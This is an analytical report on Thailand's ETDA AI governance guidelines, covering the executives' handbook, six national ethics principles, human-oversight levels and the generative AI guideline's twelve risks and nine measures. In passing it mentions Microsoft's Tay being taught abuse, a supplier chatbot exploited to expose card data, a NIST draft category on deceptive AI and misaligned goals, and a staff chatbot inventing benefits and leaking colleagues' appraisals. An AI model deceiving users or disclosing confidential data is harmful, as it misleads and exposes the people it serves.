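# Thailand's AI governance guidelines from ETDA's AI Governance Center, 2023–2025

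## What are ETDA's AI guidelines, and where do they come from?

ETDA's AI guidelines are two handbooks for organisations in Thailand that use artificial intelligence. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which is under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, published the AI Governance Guideline for Executives in 2023 and the Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations in October 2024. The first covers governance structure, strategy and day-to-day operation. The second is for executives and staff in public bodies and private companies, and covers systems that produce text, images, code or other content from a prompt.

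Neither guideline is binding. ETDA's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024) states that an organisation breaks no law by ignoring it or adopting only parts of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its database of national AI policies, also classes the earlier text, *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), as non-binding. Guidance that a public body issues without legal force, and with no penalty for ignoring it, is usually called soft law.

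Ordinary law still applies. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, told the Bangkok Post in late 2024 that Thailand's data protection law, intellectual property rights and Computer Crime Act already support liability for privacy violations or personal damage. A company that leaks customer records through a chatbot could therefore be liable under the data protection law, but not under ETDA's handbook.

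Thai authorities chose soft law largely out of caution. ETDA's director, Chaichana, admitted in The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* that they lacked experience with AI. If they regulated at the wrong moment, he said, "we may abort the technology before it is born", so they would mainly watch what developed countries did. Sak likewise said that the technology moves fast and that overregulation could disrupt the ecosystem. He said a law might come "in the next few years", but in the summer of 2026 it was still a draft.

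### ETDA and its AI Governance Center

ETDA originally worked on electronic transactions, as its name suggests. It gained its AI role through the National AI Strategy and Action Plan for 2022–2027. ETDA runs one of the plan's five areas of work, which covers Thailand's social, ethical and legal readiness for AI.

For this, ETDA set up the AI Governance Clinic (AIGC). The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022) reported the launch on 8 November 2022. According to NECTEC (2022), the founding partners were NECTEC itself (the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center) and two health ministry departments, so medicine was the Clinic's first field. TUM's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* credits the design to ETDA, Digital Asia Hub Thailand and Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of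 Munich. Gasser saw the main difficulty as turning abstract principles into practice where resources are short. The government also had an economic motive. Thailand.go.th's *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)* presents AI governance as a way to win foreign investors' long-term confidence.

AIGC writes governance frameworks, advises organisations, publishes research and maintains a network of experts. On its website, ETDA describes the frameworks as being for electronic transactions "in all sectors", which ties the AI work to the agency's remit but excludes very little. An international advisory panel has nine members, including Gasser and two Thai members. A further 21 "expert fellows" do research, develop courses and give advice. They include lawyers, engineers, a medical AI researcher and a specialist from the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. AIGC has trained or advised Thai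 Life Insurance, the industrial group SCG and Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty. According to its OECD entry, *AI Governance Center* (2025), which Thailand's own contact point submitted, its training and knowledge sharing reached more than 20,000 people in 2024. This figure doesn't measure what participants did afterwards.

ETDA changed the AI Governance Clinic's name to "AI Governance Center", keeping the same initials, and was using the new name by October 2024, when it appeared in the generative AI guideline. ICT Mahidol, the computing faculty of Mahidol University, still used "AI Governance Clinic" in describing a training day on 20 September 2023. In mid-2026 ETDA was preparing to rename it again, to AI Governance Practice Center, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice*.

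### Chronology

- **Late 2020:** The National Digital Economy and Society Committee, under the prime minister's chairmanship, approves a set of AI ethics principles.
- **2 February 2021:** The Thailand AI Ethics Guideline, which contains those principles, goes before the cabinet.
- **2022:** The government forms a National AI Committee, and the cabinet approves the national AI strategy for 2022–2027.
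- **8 November 2022:** ETDA launches AIGC.
- **2023:** ETDA publishes the executives' guideline, and by 28 August is promoting it to hospitals, financial firms and government agencies.
- **30 October 2024:** The digital ministry and ETDA issue the generative AI guideline.

### What Prasert inherited and what he launched

Prasert Chandraruangthong, whose surname is also spelled Jantararuangtong, was digital minister from 1 September 2023 to 19 September 2025. He served under Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin and then Paetongtarn Shinawatra.

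ETDA's guideline for executives slightly predates Prasert's tenure. DataGuidance's *Thailand*, a legal news notice, covers an ETDA press release of 28 August 2023, four days before he took office. By then ETDA had brought together representatives of healthcare, finance and government to discuss putting the guideline into use, and had signed an agreement with Mahidol University to pilot it in medicine. OpenGov Asia's *Thailand's AI Governance Transformation* (2023) puts the number of partners at more than 33.

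Of the two guidelines, the minister launched only the one on generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations* gives the date as 30 October 2024. The Phuket News' *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines* (2024) reported it two days later, with a photograph of the minister holding up the book. Speaking to the Bangkok Post around that time, he presented both guidelines as "recently introduced" by Thailand. That is a fair description of government policy, but it obscures who was responsible for each one.

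In Bangkok Post's *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines*, he called the new guideline a step in "creating a balance between the utilisation and risk management of GenAI". He was concerned about risks to privacy, data security, employees and society. He said organisations must have a plan for supervising the technology and must consider its long-term effects. He also expected the guideline to steer them towards using the technology efficiently and to raise readiness in every sector.

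He also cited a survey of Thai organisations by ETDA and the National Science and Technology Development Agency. In 2024, 17.8% of respondents had applied AI, up from 15.2% a year earlier. The share considering it rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, while the share with no interest fell from 28.2% to 8.9%. If these figures are roughly right, most of the guideline's potential readers were interested in AI but had not yet deployed it. That was a good time to give them a governance manual, though they could easily set it aside until they started using AI.

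### The six ethics principles

Both guidelines build on the *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline*, which came from the office of the national digital committee, a body within the digital ministry, rather than from ETDA. Its four authors, including Kiattisin (เกียรติสิน) and Chansutthirangkun (จันสุทธิรางกูร), were all from Mahidol University's engineering faculty. According to Open Development Mekong's *Thailand drafts ethics guidelines for AI*, the Thai branch of an American technology company advised on the drafting. The first author, Supaporn Kiattisin, is now one of AIGC's expert fellows.

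It is unclear whether the cabinet approved the text on 2 February 2021 or only noted it. OpenGov Asia (2020) reported that the committee's office planned to ask for an endorsement, and according to the OECD entry for the executives' guideline, the cabinet approved the text. But Rachada Kongkachandra (คงคะจันทร์, 2023) writes in *แนวทางการวิจัยและพัฒนาปัญญาประดิษฐ์อย่างมีจริยธรรม*, a lecture on ethical AI research, that the cabinet "took note" of it (*rap sap*). Thai practice distinguishes between the two. In its summary of that day's meeting, the Thai government (2021) records that ministers approved a bill on fines but only noted a by-election decree. The ethics guideline, item 21 of 33, went before the cabinet, but saying that the cabinet approved it may overstate what happened.

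The first principle is competitiveness and sustainable development. People should build and use AI for the lasting benefit of humanity, society, the economy and the environment, and to make the country and region more competitive in a fair way. Research should continue so that new industries can grow. Kiattisin and colleagues tie their text to Thailand's twenty-year national strategy, which relies on digital technology and AI to strengthen industry and services. This helps explain why the code starts with competitiveness, where some readers may expect harm to come first. Their example, however, shows the wrong kind of competition, with Russian and American arms makers building weapons that select targets on their own.

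The next principle covers laws, ethics and international standards. Everyone from researcher to user should obey the law and respect privacy, dignity and human rights. Designers should put humans at the centre and leave decisions to them. Under the same principle, nobody should use AI to determine the course of a human life. Taken literally, that could cover automated decisions about loans or jobs, and the principle sets no threshold. A Thai example elsewhere in the guideline makes the intent clearer. PharmaSafe, a phone app, identifies loose pills from photographs and offers medical staff a list of similar-looking drugs. The staff then decide together which drug it is. The app identifies the right drug 95% of the time, so the human check still matters.

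The third principle, transparency and accountability, is mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. Operators should be able to explain and predict what a system does, trace its past activity and diagnose its failures. Researchers, designers, developers, providers and users are each responsible for the effects that fall within their own role. The argument is that ordinary people cannot follow how these systems work, so someone harmed by a bad decision will want to know why it was made and who is responsible. The evidence cited is weaker than the argument. It is a 2018 survey in which 54% of respondents found the results of AI security products inaccurate, which concerns accuracy more than openness.

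Under the security and privacy principle, AI should serve people and never deceive or threaten them. Developers should protect data and systems throughout a product's life and make it possible for humans to intervene. Governments should also cooperate to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, though a hospital or bank can do little about that. The two commercial examples are more useful. Attackers accessed the card details of more than 100,000 Sears and Delta Air Lines customers through a supplier's chatbot. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because hostile users had taught it to post abuse.

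Fairness covers both who benefits from AI and how systems decide. Designers should allow for diversity, avoid monopoly, reduce bias and benefit as many people as possible, especially disadvantaged groups. For important decisions, those responsible should be able to prove that the outcome is fair. Kiattisin and colleagues blame bias on unrepresentative data and the make-up of the profession, citing research that found women were 15% of AI researchers at Facebook and 10% at Google. They discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, which investigators found was biased against Black defendants. They give a more encouraging example from Thailand, where the company Sertis developed face recognition that also works on people with beards or head coverings.

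The last principle, reliability, calls for accurate and reproducible results, control over data quality, and an easy way for users to complain or report faults. The example is Amazon's face recognition tool, Rekognition, which in a 2018 test wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to people under arrest. The same example could equally illustrate fairness, since members of colour made up a fifth of Congress but nearly 40% of the errors. The six principles overlap a good deal, so an organisation that assesses each one separately will probably check some things twice.

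### UNESCO's part

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which accounts of Thai policy often mention, probably had limited influence on the six principles. UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021, nine months after the Thai ethics guideline reached the cabinet. Drafts circulated earlier, so some influence is possible, but the UNESCO work that Kiattisin and colleagues cite in their opening chapter is a 2019 report on gender gaps in digital skills.

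The link to UNESCO dates from the later period. The Bangkok Post reported in late 2024 that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation had "inspired" a series of Thai recommendations and guidelines, but did not name them. Sak spoke of the need to align AI adoption with UNESCO's ethics. Thailand also worked with UNESCO on its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a tool for judging how prepared a country is to adopt AI ethically, and agreed to co-host UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Bangkok in June 2025. According to an article on Magzter, ETDA's governance plan places UNESCO's principles in a tier for international cooperation and the two guidelines in a different tier, for use inside organisations. ETDA took its list of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

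The Bangkok Post's claim that all government agencies would have to follow "these standards" from 2025 is not good evidence that either ETDA guideline became compulsory. The claim seems inconsistent with ETDA's own statement, in a text that covers public bodies, that disregarding the generative AI guideline breaks no law. The OECD entry for the executives' guideline, which an OECD analyst updated in December 2025, also still lists that guideline as non-binding. Perhaps the newspaper meant an administrative instruction to agencies, or some other document.

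### From principles to procedure

The ethics guideline has always included processes as well as principles. Kiattisin and colleagues attached 39 process components to its six principles: six for regulators and policymakers, 28 for researchers, developers and service providers, and five for users. An organisation first chooses the relevant principles and roles and decides how mature its processes should be, on a scale from 0 to 5. It then selects the matching components, carries out the activities and tracks indicators. The possible harm guides the choice of level. For example, level 1 suits a system that could only waste staff time, and level 4 suits one that could cause death or long-term illness.

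Organisations therefore had many procedures to follow, written in process-audit terms such as portfolio management, service level agreements and configuration management, but few seem to have used them. Thailand's own contact point, which supplied the OECD entry for the executives' guideline, acknowledges there that widespread implementation of the ethics guideline "remains limited". ETDA responded with a more practical text that leaders could understand.

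ETDA presents its *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023), a set of English slides, as the layer below the national strategy and the ethics guideline, where organisations apply principles in their routine work. Compliance with the six principles is one of four elements of responsible AI, alongside achieving business objectives, obeying the law and keeping risk within the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk it has decided to accept. The principles cannot determine what that amount should be or who in the organisation decides it, so ETDA left both to the executives.

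## What does the guideline for executives ask an organisation to do?

The guideline asks executives to set up a body that oversees AI, to decide what they want from AI and how much risk they will take, and to supervise each system until they retire it. ETDA calls these three components AI Governance Structure, AI Strategy and AI Operation. This account is based on ETDA's English presentation of the guideline.

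### Structure

An organisation starts by forming an AI governance council. The council needs at least one top executive with the authority to set direction, make decisions and release resources, along with managers or representatives from the legal, compliance, business and technical teams. Regulators or outside specialists can join if necessary. Instead of creating a new committee, an organisation can give the job to its ethics board or to the team that already handles governance, risk and compliance. It can also vary the membership according to its size, staff, legal duties and risks.

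The council's work is a cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation. It directs by defining the AI strategy, setting policies and procedures, and managing risk in line with the organisation's risk appetite. It monitors whether AI is achieving its purpose, whether it complies with internal policy, the six ethics principles and the law, and whether risks are still acceptable. It then evaluates the whole arrangement, including how well its own governance works and what new threats or opportunities have appeared, and tells staff and stakeholders what it will improve. At a bank, for example, the council should notice during monitoring if a loan model's error rate is rising, and consider during evaluation whether the bank should use a model for loans at all.

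ETDA then divides responsibilities between two levels. People at the strategic level approve strategies, goals and policies, make decisions about AI use and oversee risk controls. Those at the implementation level draw up the roadmap, design the system, prepare data, build and test models, monitor their performance and keep them secure. It is sensible to separate the people who approve a system from those who build it, but the council will still depend largely on the builders to learn how a system is performing, and the presentation includes no independent audit of what they report.

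The suggested training covers business, technology and compliance. Topics include AI fundamentals, project management, statistics, deep learning, data governance and legal implications. ETDA does not specify who should learn what, so a council has to decide what each role needs, such as how much machine learning to teach its lawyers.

### Strategy and risk

Strategy has four steps. The organisation identifies areas where AI could add value, then ranks possible uses by importance and readiness. It develops a data strategy to support them, and finally writes a roadmap and builds a prototype. Because the ranking includes readiness, a valuable use may have to wait. A retailer might gain most from forecasting demand, for instance, but if each branch records sales differently, it should probably fix the records first.

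Alongside all of this, the organisation should manage risk. ETDA gives six examples: cyberattack, loss of privacy, unfair treatment, poor data, breach of rules, and damage to trust and reputation. The organisation should assess possible harm to individuals and society as well as to itself, then keep the risks within its risk appetite throughout the system's life.

ETDA refers executives to two existing frameworks for managing AI risk, which they can adapt. One is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard that extends ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. A company that already uses ISO 31000 can therefore add AI to a process its staff know.

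### How much control people should keep

One way to reduce risk is to decide how far people should be involved in a system's decisions. ETDA distinguishes three levels.

| Level | Who decides | ETDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People control all operations and make all decisions. The AI only gives information or recommendations. | AI that helps doctors analyse factors and diagnose disease |
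| Human-over-the-loop | The AI works or decides automatically, but people can intervene or stop it. | Computer vision that inspects product quality, which staff can pause if errors appear |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI works or decides automatically, and people cannot intervene or stop it. | A chatbot, or product recommendations based on customer behaviour |

The choice can be guided by the level of risk, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether a human can feasibly intervene. ETDA does not rank these factors, and they can conflict. For example, a system that blocks suspicious card payments has to act too quickly for a person to approve each decision. That may be acceptable, because the bank can unblock a card and apologise. If the harm were severe and permanent and nobody could intervene, the organisation should probably not use the system, but the three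 levels do not include that option.

The chatbot example is also odd, because a company can switch a chatbot off, as Microsoft did with Tay. A system that nobody could stop would also seem to breach the security principle in Thailand's ethics guideline. Perhaps ETDA means only that nobody checks each answer before the customer sees it. Even then, a chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours needs less control than one that advises on medicine doses. Executives would do better to apply the four factors than to copy the example.

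The Thai approach is close to that of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) also covers the level of human involvement in a separate part, alongside parts on internal governance, operations management and communication with stakeholders. A Thai company with offices in neighbouring countries would therefore find much the same tasks in both texts.

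### Operation

The council is supposed to govern the whole life of a system, which ETDA divides into solution design, data preparation, model building, deployment, monitoring and evaluation, and retirement. Including retirement is useful because an old model can keep producing answers long after the conditions it learned from have changed.

Operation also covers the people who use the service. The organisation should publish its policies on AI use, security and privacy, and explain what the system can do, its limits and the consequences of its decisions. It should tell users when they are dealing with AI and, if it allows them to turn the AI off, explain how. It should also give them a way to report problems and errors. Because ETDA's text includes the words "if allowed", the organisation does not have to let users turn the AI off, so customers entitled to know about a system may still be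 unable to avoid it.

### An illustration: a hospital and its X-rays

A hypothetical provincial hospital wants software to flag possible tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Some of its difficulties are taken from ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024), the survey that Prasert cited, which lists obstacles to AI in Thai healthcare. Executives often don't understand AI, and they change posts frequently, which interrupts projects. Medical data are plentiful but not ready for use.

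Under structure, the hospital director expands the patient safety committee's role and adds a radiologist, the head of IT and a data protection lawyer. A chest specialist from a university hospital joins as the outside expert. The committee will remain after the director leaves. The radiologist and IT staff will run the project, and the night doctors will learn what the software tends to miss.

Under strategy, the committee decides that the software would help most at night, when no radiologist is on duty. IT staff test it as a prototype on old X-rays with known diagnoses. The committee then has to turn its risk appetite into limits. It decides that the software must not miss more cases than the hospital's doctors do now, but may raise a false alarm on up to one in ten clear X-rays, because a false alarm mostly takes up reading time. The guideline has no test for whether one in ten is the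 right limit.

The four factors point towards keeping a human in the loop. The risk is high, a missed case could be fatal or infect others, and later treatment cannot fully undo the delay. It is also feasible for a doctor to intervene, since someone has to look at the X-ray anyway. The doctor therefore decides whether to accept the software's suggestion. If the hospital also let the software sort the queue of X-rays, with staff able to change the order, that part would be human-over-the-loop, so the same product can have two levels of control.

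Under operation, the hospital tests the software on its own patients before relying on it. This matters because ETDA also lists a lack of measures for testing medical AI on Thai people and a lack of clear responsibility for it. The hospital uses posters and consent forms to tell patients that AI helps to read their images. Doctors record each case in which they disagree with the software, and patients have a number to call. If a new X-ray machine changes the images and misses rise above the limit, the committee has the software retrained or retires it.

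Even if the hospital does all this, a tired doctor could still accept every suggestion without reviewing it. ETDA's later generative AI guideline lists excessive trust in outputs as a risk, but the presentation of the executives' guideline has no test of whether people actually review the outputs. The committee could devise one from the record of disagreements, because a doctor who never disagrees with the software may not be checking it.

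### The toolkits

Three tools support the framework: an AI Readiness Assessment, an AI Use Case Canvas and a Risk Assessment. The OECD's entry for *AI Governance Center* lists an AI Readiness Scan and AI risk assessment tools as examples of AIGC putting principles into practice.

The survey gives an idea of what a readiness assessment involves, though the toolkit's own questions may differ. ETDA asked organisations 29 questions about strategy, data and infrastructure, people, technology and governance. An organisation that scores below 33% is "unaware", and one between 33% and 66% is "aware". One that scores from 67% to 83% is "ready", meaning it can use already trained models in its products or processes. Above 83%, it is "competent" and can develop its own models.

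In business planning, a canvas is usually a one-page form on which a team sets out an idea. For the X-ray software, it would presumably show the purpose, users, data and expected benefit, so the committee could compare this proposal with others before spending money. The risk assessment then belongs with the choice of controls. Together the tools cover the early decisions fairly well, but judging by their names, none is for monitoring a system already in use.

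### What a small firm can do with it, and what ETDA leaves open

ETDA wants small firms to use AI. Its adviser Sak Segkhoonthod said in The Reporter Asia's *ETDA Promotes Ethical AI Use in Thailand* (2024) that AI could help them with customer data, customer service and staff management. But a firm of twelve people has no compliance team to send to a council. ETDA's flexibility on membership seems to allow the owner to take the executive's role, name one employee to monitor the system and pay a lawyer for an afternoon's advice. The firm could also do the cheapest parts of the framework at once, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot and giving them a way to reach a person.

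The lifecycle fits small firms less well, because they mostly buy AI and cannot supervise the supplier that prepares the data and builds the model. They need to know what to ask before signing a contract. In June 2024, ETDA was planning further guidelines on procurement, roadmaps and the redesign of jobs, according to The Reporter Asia. Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* reported that ETDA was still working on the procurement guideline late that year. Small firms therefore had a guideline for executives for more than a year without a companion text on buying AI.

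The guideline's largest gap concerns risk appetite, because the executives who set it may not be the people who suffer if something goes wrong. A lender could decide to accept wrongly refusing one good applicant in twenty, but the applicant has no seat on the council. The law and the six ethics principles limit what the lender may accept, and the assessment is supposed to include harm to individuals. Within those limits, the lender still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

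There is a fair case for not setting a single limit, since ETDA wrote the guideline for hospitals, banks and ministries, and none would suit them all. In GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*, ETDA's director, Chaichana Mitrpant, compared AI governance to a Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it.

A regulator responsible for one industry can give more precise guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026) from SEC Thailand, the securities regulator, includes sample criteria for scoring risk, a 12-step impact assessment and a form for assessing suppliers. It works through a simple case, a tool that summarises documents, and a high-risk one, a system that supports automated trading. For investment and trading, it also calls for a human in the loop at the final stage. The handbook came out three years after ETDA's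 guideline, when regulators had much more experience to draw on, but it gives a firm something to compare its own judgement with. A hospital or a small shop could benefit from similar help.

### Who follows the guidelines?

ETDA's figures on partners, training and AI use are encouraging, but they do not show how many organisations follow either guideline. The partner figures are the weakest evidence of adoption, because OpenGov Asia described the partner organisations as participants in brainstorming sessions. The pilot with Mahidol University was closer to a real test, but the agreement only launched it.

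Training shows ETDA's reach, but the total of 20,000 people in the OECD's entry for *AI Governance Center* combines courses such as the AI Executive Program with general knowledge sharing, so it may count someone who attended one talk alongside someone who finished a course. ETDA also mentions a lecture to senior managers at Silpakorn University and a course for trainers at SCG, who could pass the material on to colleagues. By mid-2026 it had an initial group of 40 trainers and aimed to reach 3,000 executives by 2027, according to GovInsider. Chaichana said then that the next stage would be helping organisations to implement the principles, which suggests that most had not yet done so.

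Figures on AI adoption do not show how many organisations have a council, a risk assessment or a notice to customers, since a company can adopt AI without any of these. The adoption figures also differ from each other. BDE's *The Landscape of AI Adoption in Thai Businesses*, a page from the office of the national digital committee, cites an Amazon Web Services estimate that 32% of Thai businesses had adopted AI in 2024. The page presents this as consistent with ETDA's 17.8%, though it is nearly double. The two figures describe different populations, since ETDA also surveyed public bodies.

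The best evidence on practice comes from the 103 organisations in the 2024 survey that already used AI. ETDA found that only 14% had a system for hearing from people inside and outside the organisation about its use of AI, and 41% had done nothing to communicate about it. The guideline calls for both practices, which take few resources. Governance apparently scored 46.9%, lower than every other area except technology. At most 44% of the organisations had applied the national AI ethics principles, and at least one in six did not know that the country had any.

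These results may overstate how ready Thai organisations are for AI. ETDA approached 3,758 of them and 580 replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Average readiness among AI users rose from 45.3% in 2023 to 55.1% in 2024, the guideline's first full year. But the rise could have causes other than the guideline, since the survey did not record whether organisations had used it, and the group of AI users also grew from 86 to 103.

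The survey supports ETDA's decision to write for executives. Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms* lists waiting for a policy from leaders as one of the three main reasons organisations were not yet using AI. A handbook for executives at least reaches those leaders.

SEC Thailand defines artificial intelligence in almost the same Thai words as ETDA's generative AI guideline, which is weak evidence that ETDA has also influenced other regulators. Both may have taken the definition from another source, and even if SEC Thailand copied it from ETDA, that wouldn't show that it had adopted ETDA's framework.

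There is even less evidence for the generative AI guideline. The survey took place before ETDA launched it, so it cannot show any effect. BABL AI's *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations*, a post by an AI audit firm, reported that ETDA planned to release self-assessment checklists that organisations could use to show they follow the guidance, by the end of 2025. The most concrete use is in schools. GovInsider reported that after a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and circulated it, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and simplified its generative AI guidance for them.

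## What does the generative AI guideline add?

The generative AI guideline keeps the structure, strategy and operation of the executives' guideline. ETDA adds twelve risks, nine measures for managing them, and a choice between buying, adapting and building a system. The executives' guideline is mostly about what a council should do. The newer guideline also gives duties to ordinary staff, since any of them can paste a customer's file into a chatbot.

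The Thai text has five parts: what generative AI is, its benefits and limits, its risks, the ways to adopt it, and how to govern it. ETDA distinguishes generative AI from older systems, which predict, decide or recommend, for example by forecasting sales. Generative AI creates new content that resembles its training data, using probability to find what best fits the prompt.

Several of the limits arise because the model picks likely next words. It can give a convincing answer that is false, such as advice to buy shares in a company that doesn't exist, and it can answer the same question differently each time. In one of ETDA's examples, applicants for the same job receive different descriptions of it. In another, a teacher uses AI to mark essays and cannot explain the marks.

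### The twelve risks

The twelve risks ETDA lists come from NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement that applies the American institute's general AI risk framework to generative AI. ETDA doesn't group them, but the final version of the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), suggests three groups: malfunction, misuse by people, and harm to society.

| Group | Risk | What ETDA warns of |
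|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation | Convincing but false content, or answers that contradict earlier ones |
| Malfunction | Dangerous or violent recommendations | Content that incites or threatens, including misleading images, video or audio |
| Malfunction | Toxicity, bias and homogenisation | Negative, biased or divisive content that spreads widely |
| Malfunction | Value chain | Unchecked training material from third parties, which makes outputs hard to verify |
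| Misuse | Weapons information | Help with making chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Misuse | Human-AI configuration | Too much or too little trust in outputs, and unsafe or improper use |
| Misuse | Information integrity | False information, whether accidental or deliberate |
| Misuse | Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI itself |
| Misuse | Obscene or abusive content | Pornographic, threatening or sexually abusive material |
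| Society | Environment | Energy use and carbon emissions from training models |
| Society | Intellectual property | Outputs that resemble protected works, or use a person's likeness without permission |
| All three | Data privacy | Leaks of identity card details, medical histories or addresses |

The grouping is a little untidy. NIST puts excessive trust under misuse, but a clerk who believes a wrong answer isn't misusing anything in the ordinary sense. The grouping still helps an organisation see who can act on a risk. Staff training, for instance, helps quite a lot with false information but does little about a model's carbon emissions.

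Organisations do not have to give all twelve risks the same attention. ETDA tells them to consider how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do. A furniture shop with a customer chatbot, for example, can probably review the weapons risk briefly and focus on confabulation and privacy.

### How the list differs from NIST's final version

ETDA's references list the April 2024 draft of NIST's generative AI profile. NIST published the draft on 29 April and invited comments until 2 June, according to *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), a post by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. NIST approved the final text on 25 July, three months before the Thai launch, so ETDA had some time to update its list.

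The final version still has twelve categories, and most of the changes are small. NIST moved hateful content from the category on bias to the one on dangerous content, and extended the weapons category from information to design capabilities. It also broadened the environmental category to cover running a model as well as training one. ETDA mentions only training, but the change is relevant to most Thai organisations because they will use a model someone else trained.

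The definition of human-AI configuration, or how people and AI systems work together, changed more. The draft, as Holistic AI reproduces it, included misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour by AI systems and misuse by humans. NIST removed all three from the final definition and kept over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional entanglement and treating software as a person. ETDA's Thai description includes misaligned goals and misuse, but not deception or emotional entanglement.

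Some of the larger gaps come from ETDA's translation rather than the date of the draft. Homogenisation means that outputs become too similar, but ETDA's Thai heading uses *baeng yaek*, "to divide" or "to separate", which is nearly the opposite. The draft category also included worse performance in languages other than English, which ETDA's description omits. That may be the most useful warning in the category for Thai readers, since a bank could test a chatbot in English, find it reliable, and then offer it to customers in Thai, where it works less well. The Thai heading on weapons also leaves out biological weapons, though the English label beside it includes them. A fuller translation of the April draft would have improved the list more than citing the July version, which would have helped only slightly.

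The American source may change again. NIST is revising its general framework, which ETDA recommends to executives, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That instruction applies only to the general framework, but the twelve risks in the generative AI profile include false information, bias and environmental harm. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, ETDA would have to decide whether to do the same.

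### The nine measures

Five of ETDA's measures concern people and rules:

1. Set up a governance structure that makes clear who is responsible and accountable for what.
2. Keep checking that the organisation's use of AI complies with the law.
3. Train staff in ethical use, and check that they follow good practice.
4. Decide how people and AI will work together, so that staff do not rely on it too much.
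5. Have departments cooperate, from the first risk assessment onwards.

The other four concern data and systems:

6. Govern data, including its accuracy, privacy and context, before anyone uses it with a model.
7. Evaluate the system before and after launch, and use feedback to improve it.
8. Assess tools, models and datasets from outside suppliers, and keep monitoring them.
9. Maintain cybersecurity, for example by encrypting important data and regularly reviewing access rights.

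An organisation can add its own to these nine examples. One obvious candidate is telling people when content comes from AI, which is in the executives' guideline.

The measures take up about three pages, compared with roughly 35 pages of suggested actions in NIST's final profile, so a busy manager is more likely to read them. However, ETDA has no general key showing which measure suits which risk, and instead shows the matching through two scenarios. NIST's draft included such a key. Holistic AI cites one action, aligning AI use with the law, which NIST linked to data privacy and intellectual property.

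### The staff chatbot

In the first scenario, an organisation introduces a generative AI chatbot to answer employees' questions about benefits, salary payments and performance results. The chatbot reduces the human resources department's workload, but some employees report that it gives wrong answers and reveals confidential information, such as appraisal reports.

ETDA identifies two risks here. The first is confabulation, because the chatbot describes benefits that do not exist. The second is a data privacy risk, because the chatbot uses one employee's personal data in an answer to another.

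There are also two measures, and each seems to fit one of the risks. For the wrong answers, the organisation monitors and improves the system. It adds a button for employees to mark answers as right or wrong, and investigates the causes of bad answers. ETDA suggests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a chosen set of documents and then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. For the leak, the organisation improves its data governance by controlling who can access sensitive data and specifying what data the chatbot may use.

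The button is probably the weakest part of this. An employee who asks how many days of leave she has usually doesn't know the answer, so she can't tell that "thirty" is wrong. The department would catch more errors by testing the chatbot on questions with known answers.

RAG should reduce invented benefits, because the system retrieves the real policy for the model to use, but it could also make the leak worse. If the searchable documents include everybody's appraisals, the system may find a colleague's appraisal and quote it accurately. The access rules therefore need to come first, and the chatbot should search only the files the person asking is entitled to see.

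The scenario also counts against ETDA's slides for executives, which class a chatbot as AI that people cannot stop. Here people do intervene, but only after the harm, when employees complain and the organisation changes the system. The organisation can correct a wrong leave allowance the next day, but it can't undo the disclosure of a colleague's appraisal. The chatbot could sensibly answer general questions about benefits by itself and pass questions about an individual's pay or performance to a person. This would fit the newer guideline, in which ETDA tells organisations to match human involvement to the risk and the possible harm.

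### The credit card advertisement

In the second scenario, a bank's marketing team uses generative AI to write advertisements for credit cards. The AI might misstate a card's benefits, leave out conditions or copy another company's copyrighted advertisement too closely. ETDA makes marketing staff responsible for checking the text, and a person accepts or rejects it. The bank also reviews copyright law and its AI supplier's terms, and trains staff to verify facts and report unsuitable outputs.

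ETDA classifies a false claim about the bank's card as confabulation when the AI produces it, and as an information integrity problem when the marketing team presents it to customers. Using both categories is useful because the bank can't prevent every model error, but it can stop its staff from publishing the model's output unread.

ETDA's two scenarios cover four of the twelve risks and six of the nine measures. The measures without a worked example include supplier checks and cybersecurity, both of which an organisation that buys its AI will need.

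### Adopter, customizer or maker

An organisation's responsibilities also depend on how much of the system it controls. ETDA describes three ways of using generative AI, in order of complexity, and an organisation can use more than one.

An adopter uses a finished product, for example when a marketing team drafts text with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The adopter has little say in how the supplier trained the model, but it chooses the supplier and decides what staff may type in and what they do with the results.

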